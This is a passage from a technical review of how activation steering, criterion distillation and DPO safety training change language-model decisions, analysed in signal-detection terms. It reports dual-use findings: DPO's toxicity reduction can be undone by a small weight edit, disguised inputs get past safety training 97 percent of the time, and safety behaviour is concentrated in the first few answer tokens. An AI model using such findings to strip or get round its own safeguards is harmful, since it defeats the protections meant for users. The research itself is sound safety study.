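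*HARC* found that the similarity between the two directions varies with depth, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers. A vector from another layer might therefore shift activations along both. *Harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions, and that such directions can pick up wording or sentence structure instead of meaning. A constant harmfulness vector might therefore raise the perceived harm of some requests much more than others.

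Refusal directions are more consistent across kinds of harm, and they may depend more on how developers train the model to be an assistant. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the refusal direction changed during that training, while the direction separating true from false statements stayed similar.

### Steering only when a detector responds

Conditional activation steering (CAST), introduced in 2024, applies a constant vector to some requests rather than to every request. It steers if the hidden state is similar enough to a stored direction that represents the condition for steering, and otherwise does not steer.

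Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no rule with a continuous one. Their method, DSAS, trains a small classifier at each steered layer to distinguish text that needs steering from text that doesn't. For a steering vector v and strength λ, the new hidden state is

h' = h + g(h)λv, with g(h) = σ(θ·h + b).

Here θ and b are the classifier's weights, and σ is the logistic function, so g(h) lies between 0 and 1. The direction v is fixed, but the size of the shift depends on the input, as it does in a rank-one weight update.

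Suppose a harm score averages 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and the full vector would raise it by 1.5. If g is 0.9 for every harmful request and 0.1 for every harmless one, the averages become 2.35 and −0.85. The gap between them grows from 2 to 3.2, whereas a constant vector would leave it at 2.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on toxic language and not on refusal. They trained each classifier on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, then measured the toxicity of the models' continuations on a separate set of prompts. To compare methods fairly, they chose settings that limited the damage to ordinary text prediction and to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Toxicity was:

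| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Constant vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Same kind of vector with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

DSAS reduced toxicity further than constant steering in all three models, and the two methods' MMLU scores differed by less than 0.2 points. Adding a condition doesn't always help, though, since CAST did much worse than the constant vector in Gemma.

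In an experiment with an image generator, researchers tried to blur pictures of one concept, such as bananas, without changing other pictures. Across six such concepts, constant steering blurred the target and unrelated pictures about equally. DSAS blurred the target pictures much more and left the unrelated ones mostly unchanged.

An invented example shows what a detector could do for refusal. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones, for a d' of 1.9, and that steering makes it refuse any request to which it is applied:

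| When steering is on | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Always | 100% | 100% | none |
| For 95% of harmful and 5% of harmless requests | 98% | 10% | 3.3 |
| For a random half of all requests | 80% | 53% | 0.8 |

The vector is identical in the last three rows. The system discriminates well only in the row with a good detector, so all the improvement comes from the detector. (The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the model's.)

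DSAS is consistent with this. When its classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of text, its output stays near 0.5 for every input, and the method becomes constant steering at a lower strength.

DSAS trains its detector on only 64 labeled sentences. The detector is a classifier that takes the model's own activations as input, so it can only use distinctions that the model already represents, and the labels determine which of these control the steering. As with the prompts trained by DRO, separating harmful and harmless requests better therefore doesn't require the underlying model to learn anything new about harm.

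The harmfulness signal described above could serve as such a detector. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a classifier built on Qwen2's hidden states identified 75 percent of persuasively worded harmful prompts, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Qwen2 had complied with these prompts, so its hidden states contained information about their harmfulness that had not led it to refuse.

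## Steering and training a model's readiness to act

Dong and colleagues changed the same language models in two ways, one meant to move the threshold for acting and the other to improve discrimination, and checked which change carried over to other tasks. The models had to decide whether an action, such as switching on an appliance or calling a software tool, was warranted. A hit is a warranted action, a false alarm is an unwarranted one, and a lower criterion means the model acts more readily.

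### The humidifier test

Their test, FLIPACT, describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be a wise choice. A rule computes the answer. The state v is 0 when everything is as it should be, negative when there is too little of something and positive when there is too much. A tool has a direction δ, which is +1 if it adds and −1 if it removes, and a magnitude μ from 1 to 3. The evidence for acting is how much closer the tool brings the state to the goal:

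ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|.

The correct answer is Yes if ΔU is positive and No otherwise. Suppose that a humidifier and a dehumidifier both have a magnitude of 2:

| Room | Tool | State afterwards | ΔU | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very dry (v = −2) | Humidifier | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Very dry (v = −2) | Dehumidifier | −4 | −2 | No |
| Very wet (v = +2) | Dehumidifier | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Very wet (v = +2) | Humidifier | +4 | −2 | No |
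| Slightly dry (v = −1) | Humidifier | +1 | 0 | No |

The first four questions require the same knowledge of what the two appliances do. A model that always gives the same answer, whether Yes or No, gets two of them right. In the last row, the humidifier overshoots and leaves the room as far from the goal as before.

The main set has 1,880 questions, half with the answer Yes. A classifier given only the wording of the questions performed at chance, so a model can't succeed by vocabulary alone.

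Dong and colleagues fitted each model's answers with

log-odds of Yes = a(ΔU − τ).

As before, the slope a measures sensitivity and the crossing point τ measures the criterion, so a reluctant model has a positive τ. The researchers could estimate τ well for 21 models, and 16 of those were clearly reluctant.

The formula simplifies what models do, because they responded to the sign of the evidence but hardly at all to its size. The median Yes-rate was 13 percent at ΔU = −1, 40 percent at 0, 43 percent at +1 and 52 percent at +2. Models accepted a slight overshoot about as often as a helpful action. In 9 of the 21 models, the Yes-rate never reached one half at any level of evidence, so τ for those models is only the point where the fitted curve would cross one half.

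### Steering toward action

To build a steering vector, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict a model's own Yes or No answers on FLIPACT from its hidden state, without using the correct answers. They added the classifier's weight vector to the hidden state of five models and tested them on When2Call, where a model must decide whether to call a software tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that no tool can help. A tool call was correct in half of the 600 examples.

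The steering strength for each model was the one that lowered c most while keeping d' within 25 percent of its original value. This rule excludes larger changes in d', so it partly explains why d' stayed stable under steering.

The criterion moved toward acting in all five models, by 0.53 in Mistral-Small-24B but only 0.03 in phi-4. Qwen3-8B, gemma-2-9b and Mistral-Small-24B passed two controls. Their shifts were at least three times as large as those from other directions of the same size, and over two thirds of each shift remained after the researchers removed any overlap with directions for refusal, sycophancy and general engagement. In Qwen3.5-27B, the vector had no more effect than a random one. Phi-4's small shift disappeared when the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half. In a wider set of 16 models, 11 moved significantly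 toward acting, but only 4 of those 11 passed both controls.

In Qwen3-8B, such a shift produced both new hits and new false alarms. Without steering, the model called a tool in 244 of the 300 cases that needed one and in 90 of the 300 that did not. With steering, the counts rose to 251 and 110. In one new hit, the user had asked for a flight's status and supplied the ticket number. One new false alarm came from a request for a sensor reading, where the steered model made up a time span that the user had not given. These counts give a fall in c from −0.18 to −0.32 and in d' from 1.4 to 1.3. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points because the model was already somewhat too ready to call tools.

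### Putting the shift into the weights

A steering vector acts only while it is switched on. To make the change permanent, Dong and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher was the student itself with steering on. Each student received a LoRA adapter and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token at the point of answering:

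L = Σ KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student),

summed over 940 training questions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers call this criterion distillation.

For comparison, they trained the same four models on the correct answers to those 940 questions and 263 others. Neither training set shared a tool or a situation with the 940 test questions. The results, averaged over three training runs, were:

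| Model | Measure | Before | After criterion distillation | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | a | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| | τ | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| | Accuracy | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | a | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 |
| | τ | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| | Accuracy | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | a | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 |
| | τ | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| | Accuracy | 59% | 61% | 83% |
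| Mistral-Small-24B | a | 0.59 | +0.42 | 1.16 |
| | τ | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |
| | Accuracy | 59% | 62% | 79% |

In the fitted curves for Qwen3-8B, the probability of Yes for a helpful action with ΔU = +2 rose from 46 percent before training to 91 percent after distillation and to 90 percent after training on correct answers. For a harmful action with ΔU = −2, the probability rose from 12 percent to 52 percent after distillation but fell to 10 percent after training on correct answers.

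Distillation raised Qwen3-8B's answer at ΔU = 0 from about −1.1 to +1.2 in log-odds, which is close to the effect of a blanket prior with k = 2.3. No model's sensitivity changed significantly. The researchers could rule out a change larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but not for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

The researchers compared how strongly Qwen3-8B favored Yes over No on 354 matched pairs of test questions. The questions in each pair involved the same tool but opposite states, such as using a hotplate on very cold food and on very hot food. Distillation raised the preference for Yes on every question in every run. The model favored Yes more strongly for the question that warranted acting than for its partner in 69 percent of pairs before distillation and in 68 to 69 percent afterwards.

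Before distillation, the model answered No to both questions in 189 of the pairs. Afterwards, it answered both correctly in 50 of those pairs and answered Yes to both in 98. In the 50 pairs, a shift toward Yes made the model's answers distinguish hot food from cold, although its overall ability to rank the two had not improved. Newly correct answers on selected examples are therefore poor evidence that a model understands the content better.

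Distillation from a teacher steered with a random vector of the same size barely moved τ. This is a weak control, since the random vector also disturbed the answers less than the real vector did, by a factor of 16 in Qwen3-8B and 40 in Mistral-Small-24B. The researchers therefore strengthened eight random vectors, two for each model, aiming to disturb the answers as much as the real one did. Four left τ about where it was and the other four made the model give the same answer to every question, so none lowered τ while preserving discrimination.

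Training on correct answers raised a by 0.5 to 1.2 and moved τ close to zero. The same training with shuffled answers lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the link between questions and answers, not from practice with the format.

### The shallow change travels further

Dong and colleagues tested the trained models on six other benchmarks. Four concern when to act, including When2Call and QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve it. The other two concern planning, such as whether one step of a recipe must come before another.

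After criterion distillation, c moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score. The gain from training on correct answers was limited to FLIPACT. On the other benchmarks, its effects on d' and c were positive for some models and negative for others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size.

These results complicate the word "shallow", because an intervention can be shallow in its use of content without being narrow or fragile. Criterion distillation did not make the models better at telling when an action is warranted, yet its effect was general. Training on correct answers did make them better at this, but only for the kind of question it had covered. Dong and colleagues suggest that FLIPACT's answers teach basic physical knowledge about tools, which adds little to decisions about calling software.

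Training on correct labels can even worsen a model's judgments of other kinds of text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) fine-tuned a model on data that included 2,000 correct labels for whether a human or an AI had written a news text. The labels improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but inverted them for chat messages. A classifier trained on the original model's hidden states for news texts showed the same reversal, so the labels may have taught the model to rely on a cue that indicates the opposite in chats. A uniform shift couldn't have caused the reversal, because adding the same amount to every text's score doesn't change the order of the scores.

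The distilled shift kept its direction on new tasks, but its size varied greatly. In Qwen3-8B, c fell by 1.97 on QuestBench and by only 0.05 on When2Call.

The AUC measures discrimination without relying on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that warrants acting scores higher than a randomly chosen case that doesn't, counting ties as half. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the AUC. Criterion distillation changed it by at most about 0.01 on the five benchmarks where it could be calculated.

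On QuestBench, Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72 while its AUC fell by 0.01. The two evidence curves had unequal widths, so moving the threshold changed d' without improving discrimination. Anyone who looked only at d' would have concluded that distillation taught the model to recognize solvable problems.

*Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how language models judge misinformation, found a similar separation in Llama-3.1-8B. Three kinds of added message, including unrelated ones, moved c by 0.28 to 0.33 and changed the AUC by less than 0.005. But in Gemma-2-27B, a plain warning and fact-checked examples each raised the AUC by 0.06 to 0.07, so short additions to a prompt can sometimes improve discrimination.

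### When a blanket shift is the right correction

If a model discriminates reasonably well but sets its threshold in the wrong place, moving the threshold makes it more accurate. With d' = 1.5 and c = 0.9, a model acts in 44 percent of the cases that warrant it and 5 percent of those that don't. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case, is 70 percent. Lowering c to 0 raises balanced accuracy to 77 percent, but lowering c by another 0.9 brings it back to 70 percent, now with too many false alarms.

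Criterion distillation followed this pattern. Balanced accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points in all ten model-benchmark combinations where the model began too reluctant to act. Where the model began too ready to act, accuracy mostly fell by up to 4 points or stayed within its margin of error. The exception was Mistral-Small-24B, whose accuracy fell by almost 10 points on When2Tool, a benchmark about whether a task needs a tool. The model already caught nearly every task that needed one, so the shift could do little except add false alarms.

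Models that act too readily need the opposite correction. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied six models that often called a tool when they should have asked the user for more information. They identified internal features that predict calling and others that predict not calling, and took the difference m between the average activations of the two groups. They then fitted

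log-odds of a call = βm + β₀.

The offset β₀ was positive in every model, so the models favored calling even when the two groups of features were equally active. Moving m by −β₀/β on every request cancels the offset. The shift raised accuracy on requests that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, with little loss on requests that did need one. Unwarranted calls tended to lie closer to the threshold than warranted ones, so the same shift could remove more of them. The zero point of m depends on which features the researchers select, so the gain in accuracy is stronger evidence for the correction than the positive offset.

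Adding a constant vector may also do more than shift the log-odds equally on every input. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, used one vector to move the rate of tool calls from near 0 to over 90 percent. In Qwen3-4B, the extra searches fell mostly on questions about obscure subjects, which the model could not answer from memory, and accuracy rose from 29 to 56 percent. Before steering, the model's tendency to search had been nearly the same for obscure and well-known subjects, so an equal shift would have added searches to both about equally. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers measured this tendency at the first token of the answer and some calls begin later.

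### Readiness to act or a preference for "Yes"

On a Yes-or-No test, a model that becomes readier to act looks the same as one that merely says "Yes" more often. Dong and colleagues separated the two by reversing the questions. They asked whether using the humidifier is unwise, whether the person should avoid it, or whether it is a mistake, instead of whether it is wise. On these reversed questions, a model that has become readier to act should say "No" more often.

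The researchers first applied this check to 16 unmodified models. Seven remained reluctant under all three reversed wordings. Four others, including Qwen3.5-9B, tended to answer "No" regardless of wording, so they appeared reluctant under one wording and eager under the other. The researchers split τ into a threshold, which stays the same when the wording reverses, and a preference for one word, which changes sign. For Qwen3.5-9B, the threshold was +0.3 and the preference for "No" was +3.0, so nearly all of its apparent reluctance came from its preference for "No".

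The same method splits the effect of criterion distillation. These are the changes in how often each model chose to act, in percentage points:

| Model | Original wording | Reversed wordings | Readiness to act | Preference for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +30 | −11 | +9 | +20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +7 | −3 | +2 | +5 |
| gemma-3-12b | +9 | −11 | −1 | +10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +21 | −3 | +9 | +12 |

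In every model, the preference for "Yes" accounts for more than half of the effect. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B also became somewhat more ready to act, while the other two hardly did.

This makes the results on other benchmarks look less impressive, since four of the six use Yes or No answers. To test whether anything besides a general shift toward "Yes" carried over, the researchers built a second teacher without steering, by adding a constant to the score of "Yes". On those four benchmarks, students trained on it moved at least as far as the criterion-distilled ones.

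The criterion-distilled students moved further in every run on When2Call and on a test with free-form replies, neither of which has "Yes" as an answer. The differences averaged only 0.03 to 0.07 in c. Criterion distillation therefore passed on some general readiness to act, but much less than the shifts on the Yes-or-No benchmarks suggest.

The researchers also compared steering itself with a constant. Pushing the five steered models toward acting on five benchmarks lowered accuracy in 12 of the 25 model-benchmark combinations. When they used 50 labeled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push, or to choose no push, accuracy fell in only one combination.

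A constant for the answer token, chosen in the same way, did at least as well as steering in 19 of the 20 combinations where the two could be compared. The exception was gemma-2-9b on When2Tool, where steering raised accuracy by 11 points and the constant raised it by 7.5.

By construction, a constant added to the answer token shifts the log-odds equally for every input. If it works as well as a steering vector, the vector's success gives no reason to think that the vector used the input's content. But the 19 in 20 figure overstates the strength of this comparison, because the constant had no clear effect on accuracy in 15 of the combinations, so steering often had little to beat. The method also needs a fixed answer token, which an ordinary written refusal doesn't have.

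### Fear and earthquake damage

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) is a second test of steering against a constant, in a model that assesses buildings after earthquakes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the damage in photographs of 65 buildings, then rated each building green, yellow or red, with red meaning unsafe. It rated only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings red, and none of the other 28. Here c measures the model's bias against rating a building red.

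Zhou tried to make the model more cautious with a fear vector. The vector was the average hidden state for photographs of frightening scenes minus the average for neutral ones, after filters had removed images of damaged buildings and disasters. Zhou fixed the vector's strength before testing it on the buildings.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings rated red | Other buildings rated red | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
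| No steering | 10 of 37 (27.0%) | 0 of 28 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Fear vector added | 28 of 37 (75.7%) | 10 of 28 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Random vector added | 12 of 37 (32.4%) | 2 of 28 | 0.92 | +0.90 |

Adding the fear vector greatly increased the number of red ratings, and subtracting it eliminated them. Neither the random vector nor the happiness vector significantly changed how many unsafe buildings the model caught. The vector's direction therefore mattered, and the fear vector mainly changed the criterion.

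The fall in d' from 1.52 to 1.03 is harder to interpret. There were no false alarms without steering, so the starting value depends on the correction for zero counts. If the true false-alarm rate without steering had been about 5 percent, d' would have started near 1.03 and not fallen at all. At that rate, a test on 28 buildings would still produce no false alarms about one time in four. The random vector produced only two false alarms, but it lowered d' by 0.6.

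Zhou also lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's probability of a red rating until it gave 38 red ratings, as many as with the fear vector. This doesn't change how the model ranks the buildings, yet d' fell to 0.53. Steering thus preserved more discrimination than changing the threshold did, the opposite of what one would expect from Dong and colleagues' constant-bias results. But this is weak evidence that steering is better, because it comes from one model and a difference of three buildings of each kind. The values of d' and c imply that the model correctly rated 25 unsafe buildings red with 13 false alarms at the lower threshold, and 28 with 10 false alarms under steering.

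The fear vector affected the final decision mainly by changing how the model described the damage. When Zhou steered the model only while it wrote the descriptions, the share of unsafe buildings rated red rose by 45.9 points, or 94.4 percent of the full effect. Steering only the later rating stage, with the descriptions held fixed, raised that share by 2.7 points.

The average severity of the descriptions rose both when Zhou added the vector and when Zhou subtracted it, but the ratings moved in opposite directions, so more alarming descriptions alone don't explain the change in ratings. A large shift in c can therefore come from changes in how a model describes its input, even when a threshold shift summarizes the resulting decisions well.

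## Preference training that teaches a model to avoid toxic text

Dong and colleagues designed criterion distillation to move a threshold. Ordinary safety training has no such aim, and whether it still produces a uniform shift depends on the method and the data. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss for one pair is

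L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and β controls how strongly training holds the two together. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of y⁺ and halving that of y⁻ lowers the loss to 0.63.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They made 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was generated while a toxicity classifier steered GPT-2 toward insults and obscenities. Every pair rewards less toxic text, so applying the same push away from toxicity on every input can lower the DPO loss, whereas a uniform push can't lower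 the main loss in DRO.

### Finding the toxic vectors

Each feed-forward step in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 units, or neurons. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector v, which it adds to the residual stream. (Attention also has keys and values, but those are separate.) For an input x, the step adds

Σ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = GeLU(kᵢ·x).

GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values between 0 and about −0.17.

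Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden states for 561,808 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and it reached 94 percent accuracy. They selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the classifier's weights. The tokens these vectors make more likely include swear words and insults.

To test whether the vectors contribute to toxic output, the researchers gave GPT-2 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text and scored its continuations with an automated detector. The average toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting one of the toxic value vectors at the last layer lowered it to 0.305, and DPO lowered it to 0.208. DPO also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 21.7 to 23.3, which means the model became slightly worse at predicting it.

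### An offset made of many small changes

DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors or the model's other parameters, which all had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. But the toxic neurons became less active on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues attribute this to an offset δ, the change in activations just before a toxic neuron's layer. The offset moves the residual stream out of the region where k·x is positive, so the neuron adds almost nothing.

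As with a steering vector, even a constant offset would affect neurons unevenly. If δ lowers k·x by 2.5 for every prompt, an activation of 1.95 drops to −0.15, while one already near zero stays near zero. The offset therefore removes toxic content only from neurons that were contributing it.

The offset builds up from small changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to δ, but they still shift the output toward δ because most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and GeLU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation. If the activation is −0.1 and the value vector moves by −d, the neuron's output moves by +0.1d.

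If each of these neurons had the same negative activation on every prompt, the offset would be a constant vector. In practice the activations vary, so the offset can too. Lee and colleagues leave open whether training only the model's bias terms, which add the same numbers for every input, would have worked as well.

The study describes the shift as consistent and linear, but its evidence is a set of plots of hidden states from four layers before and after DPO. The plots show only two directions, the average shift and the main direction of variation, and leave out the other 1,022 dimensions. The average movement along the first direction is positive by construction. The study doesn't report how closely each prompt's shift matches the average. All the plotted prompts also came from a collection meant to elicit toxic text, so the plots can't show whether hidden states for harmless prompts moved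 by the same amount.

### A capacity that remains

After DPO, a small edit to GPT-2's weights brought its toxicity back to 0.458, about the level before DPO, without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The training was shallow because it left the model able to produce toxic text, and that behavior was easy to restore.

Whether the old behavior can be restored is a separate question from whether the offset is constant. Suppose DPO had built a perfect detector that silenced the toxic neurons only when they were about to produce an insult. The change would depend entirely on content, yet someone with access to the weights could still remove the detector and get the old model back. Training could also shift every input equally while erasing the toxic value vectors, which would leave much less to restore.

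Larger models also keep much of what they learned before safety training. Du and colleagues mapped where Llama-3.1-8B stores simple facts, and the maps from before and after post-training had correlations of at least 0.98. This result is about facts, not harmful abilities.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, disputed the role of the toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models with DPO on the same kind of pairs. Then, in each original model, they set the activations of selected neurons to their average values after DPO. If silencing toxic neurons explains the effect of DPO, changing those neurons alone should reproduce most of it.

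The table gives the share of DPO's reduction in toxicity that each intervention achieved. The last two columns follow from the published toxicity scores.

| Model | Toxicity, before → after DPO | 256 most toxic neurons | One constant vector | Four groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 23.9% | 70% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3.1% | 63% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% | 94% |
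| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 50% | 117% |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the reduction in toxicity. Most of the reduction comes from slight changes across all the feed-forward neurons. The four groups contain the neurons whose changes reduced toxicity, a little over half of all neurons. They are sorted by whether their value vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. The other neurons moved toward toxicity during DPO, which is probably why changing only the four groups can outperform DPO. (GPT-2's starting score differs from the one in Lee and colleagues' study because Yang and colleagues used a different detector.)

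These results undermine the claim that DPO works mainly by silencing toxic neurons, but they don't show that the offset varies with the prompt. The four-group intervention reproduced at least 85 percent of the reduction using activations averaged over all 1,199 prompts, which contain no information about how DPO changed the response to any particular prompt. Subtracting the constant vector from the last layer at every token achieved between half and nearly all of the reduction. A uniform shift can therefore produce much of DPO's effect on toxic prompts, though this doesn't establish that DPO itself produces a uniform shift.

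Yang and colleagues agree that the training is shallow. They suggest that changes spread this thinly only mask harmful capabilities, so small disruptions in many parts of the model could bring those capabilities back.

### Measuring the shift prompt by prompt

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two general preference datasets and measured how training shifted the final-layer activations for each held-out prompt. The cosine similarity between a prompt's shift and the average shift was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's hidden states nearly restored the original behavior.

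Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". The measurements support a shift in a common direction across prompts, but they don't show that its size is constant. The paper summarizes the shift as α(x)v, where the size α(x) may differ between prompts, as it does for a rank-one weight update. Raina and colleagues also did not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

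A cosine of 0.95 doesn't rule out a content-sensitive effect. In the earlier invented example, the shifts (3, 1) and (3, −1) each have that cosine with their average, yet they can have opposite effects on refusal.

Raina and colleagues also argue mathematically that, for a given pair of preferred and rejected tokens, DPO pushes the final hidden state h in the same direction whatever the prompt is. The log-probability of the preferred token minus that of the rejected one equals h·(e⁺ − e⁻), where e⁺ and e⁻ are the output vectors of the two tokens, so DPO pushes h along e⁺ − e⁻. But Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that different examples have different pairs of tokens, so this identity alone doesn't imply one direction for all of them.

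### Harmful and harmless inputs before and after training

The clearest evidence against a uniform shift comes from Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with something to perform it on. Whether an input is safe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but harmful with "bomb". They then used DPO and two other methods to train the models to refuse unsafe inputs and still carry out safe ones.

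The researchers measured how strongly the change in a late layer's weights affected each input. The effect was substantial for unsafe inputs and almost zero for safe ones, especially after DPO. Although the change was sensitive to content, it was still easy to evade. Inputs disguised to get past the training produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, and the weight change barely affected them. One type of disguise succeeded 97 percent of the time against a DPO-trained model.

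The training data may explain why this result differs from Lee and colleagues' account. Their pairs all favored less toxic text, while Jain and colleagues' data required opposite responses to safe and unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues also found that safe and unsafe instructions formed more distinct clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 than in the pretrained versions. However, the chat versions had also received training other than safety training.

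In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used mixed data, training Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of disguised harmful requests and harmless ones. They approximated the effect on a hidden state x by Wx + b. If training had shifted every input equally, W would be the identity matrix and b would be the whole shift. They instead found meaningful structure in W minus the identity. One dominant direction predicted refusal, and smaller ones responded to features such as role-play or words like "imagine" and "hypothetical". They did not analyze b, so training could have added a uniform shift as well.

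*GRAFT* compared four models before and after preference training. Their representations of safe prompts changed more than those of unsafe ones, the reverse of Jain and colleagues' result. But *GRAFT* measured how representations change direction from layer to layer, while Jain and colleagues measured how strongly a weight change acts on an input. Neither result fits a shift that is the same for every prompt.

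A student model trained on a steered teacher doesn't always acquire the teacher's shift. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a student learned safe behavior from a teacher with an added refusal direction. On 300 general prompts, the teacher's hidden states moved far from the original model's, while the student's overlapped almost completely with the original model's. The comparison is a two-dimensional plot, which could hide smaller shifts.

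Behavioral evidence is more mixed. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied the feed-forward weights of a safety-trained model into its original version. The hybrid refused 19 of 30 harmful prompts and 11 of 30 harmless ones. Copying the attention weights instead produced 5 refusals of harmful prompts and none of harmless ones. So in this model, the same broad set of weights produces both proper refusal and over-refusal. The test used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered, so 11 in 30 is not an ordinary over-refusal rate. In a second pair of models, copying the feed-forward weights produced refusals of 21 of 30 harmful prompts and none of 5 harmless ones. With only five harmless prompts, there would be no refusals about one time in ten even if the true rate were the same as in the first pair.

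### Shallow in the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls safety training "shallow" when it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the same instructions. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered that rate to 2.1 percent.

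The KL divergence between the token probabilities of safety-trained and pretrained models was much larger at the first few tokens of a set of harmful answers than at later ones. Once an answer had begun harmfully, the safety-trained models often continued it.

A change can be shallow in this sense and still depend on content. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones. Training that changes only the first token of its answers to harmful requests could raise the first figure to 95 percent without changing the second, which would increase d' from 1.9 to 3.3. A steering vector applied throughout the answer, by contrast, can change every token without making the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

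A uniform shift in log-odds can also look shallow by this measure, because it changes the probabilities more where refusing and answering are both likely. Suppose training adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing at every position. If the model was equally likely to refuse or answer at the first token, the probability of refusing rises from 50 to 88 percent, and the KL divergence is 0.33. Well into a harmful answer, the probability might rise from 0.1 to 0.7 percent, with a divergence of only 0.008.

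Developers can make the effect last longer. Qi and colleagues did so by training on answers that begin with harmful text and then turn into refusals. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a version of DPO that trains in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100.

A model whose safety behavior is shallow may still detect harmful content, and may do so increasingly well as it continues to write a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply at later points in an answer. The hidden states at those tokens distinguished harmful content more clearly as the answer went on.

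## Traces of narrow fine-tuning on unrelated text

The contrast between Lee and colleagues' results and those of Jain and colleagues suggests that uniform training data encourage a uniform shift. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines models fine-tuned only on examples about one narrow subject. This training changed the models' activations even on unrelated text, and the change was clear enough to reveal the subject.

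### The Activation Difference Lens

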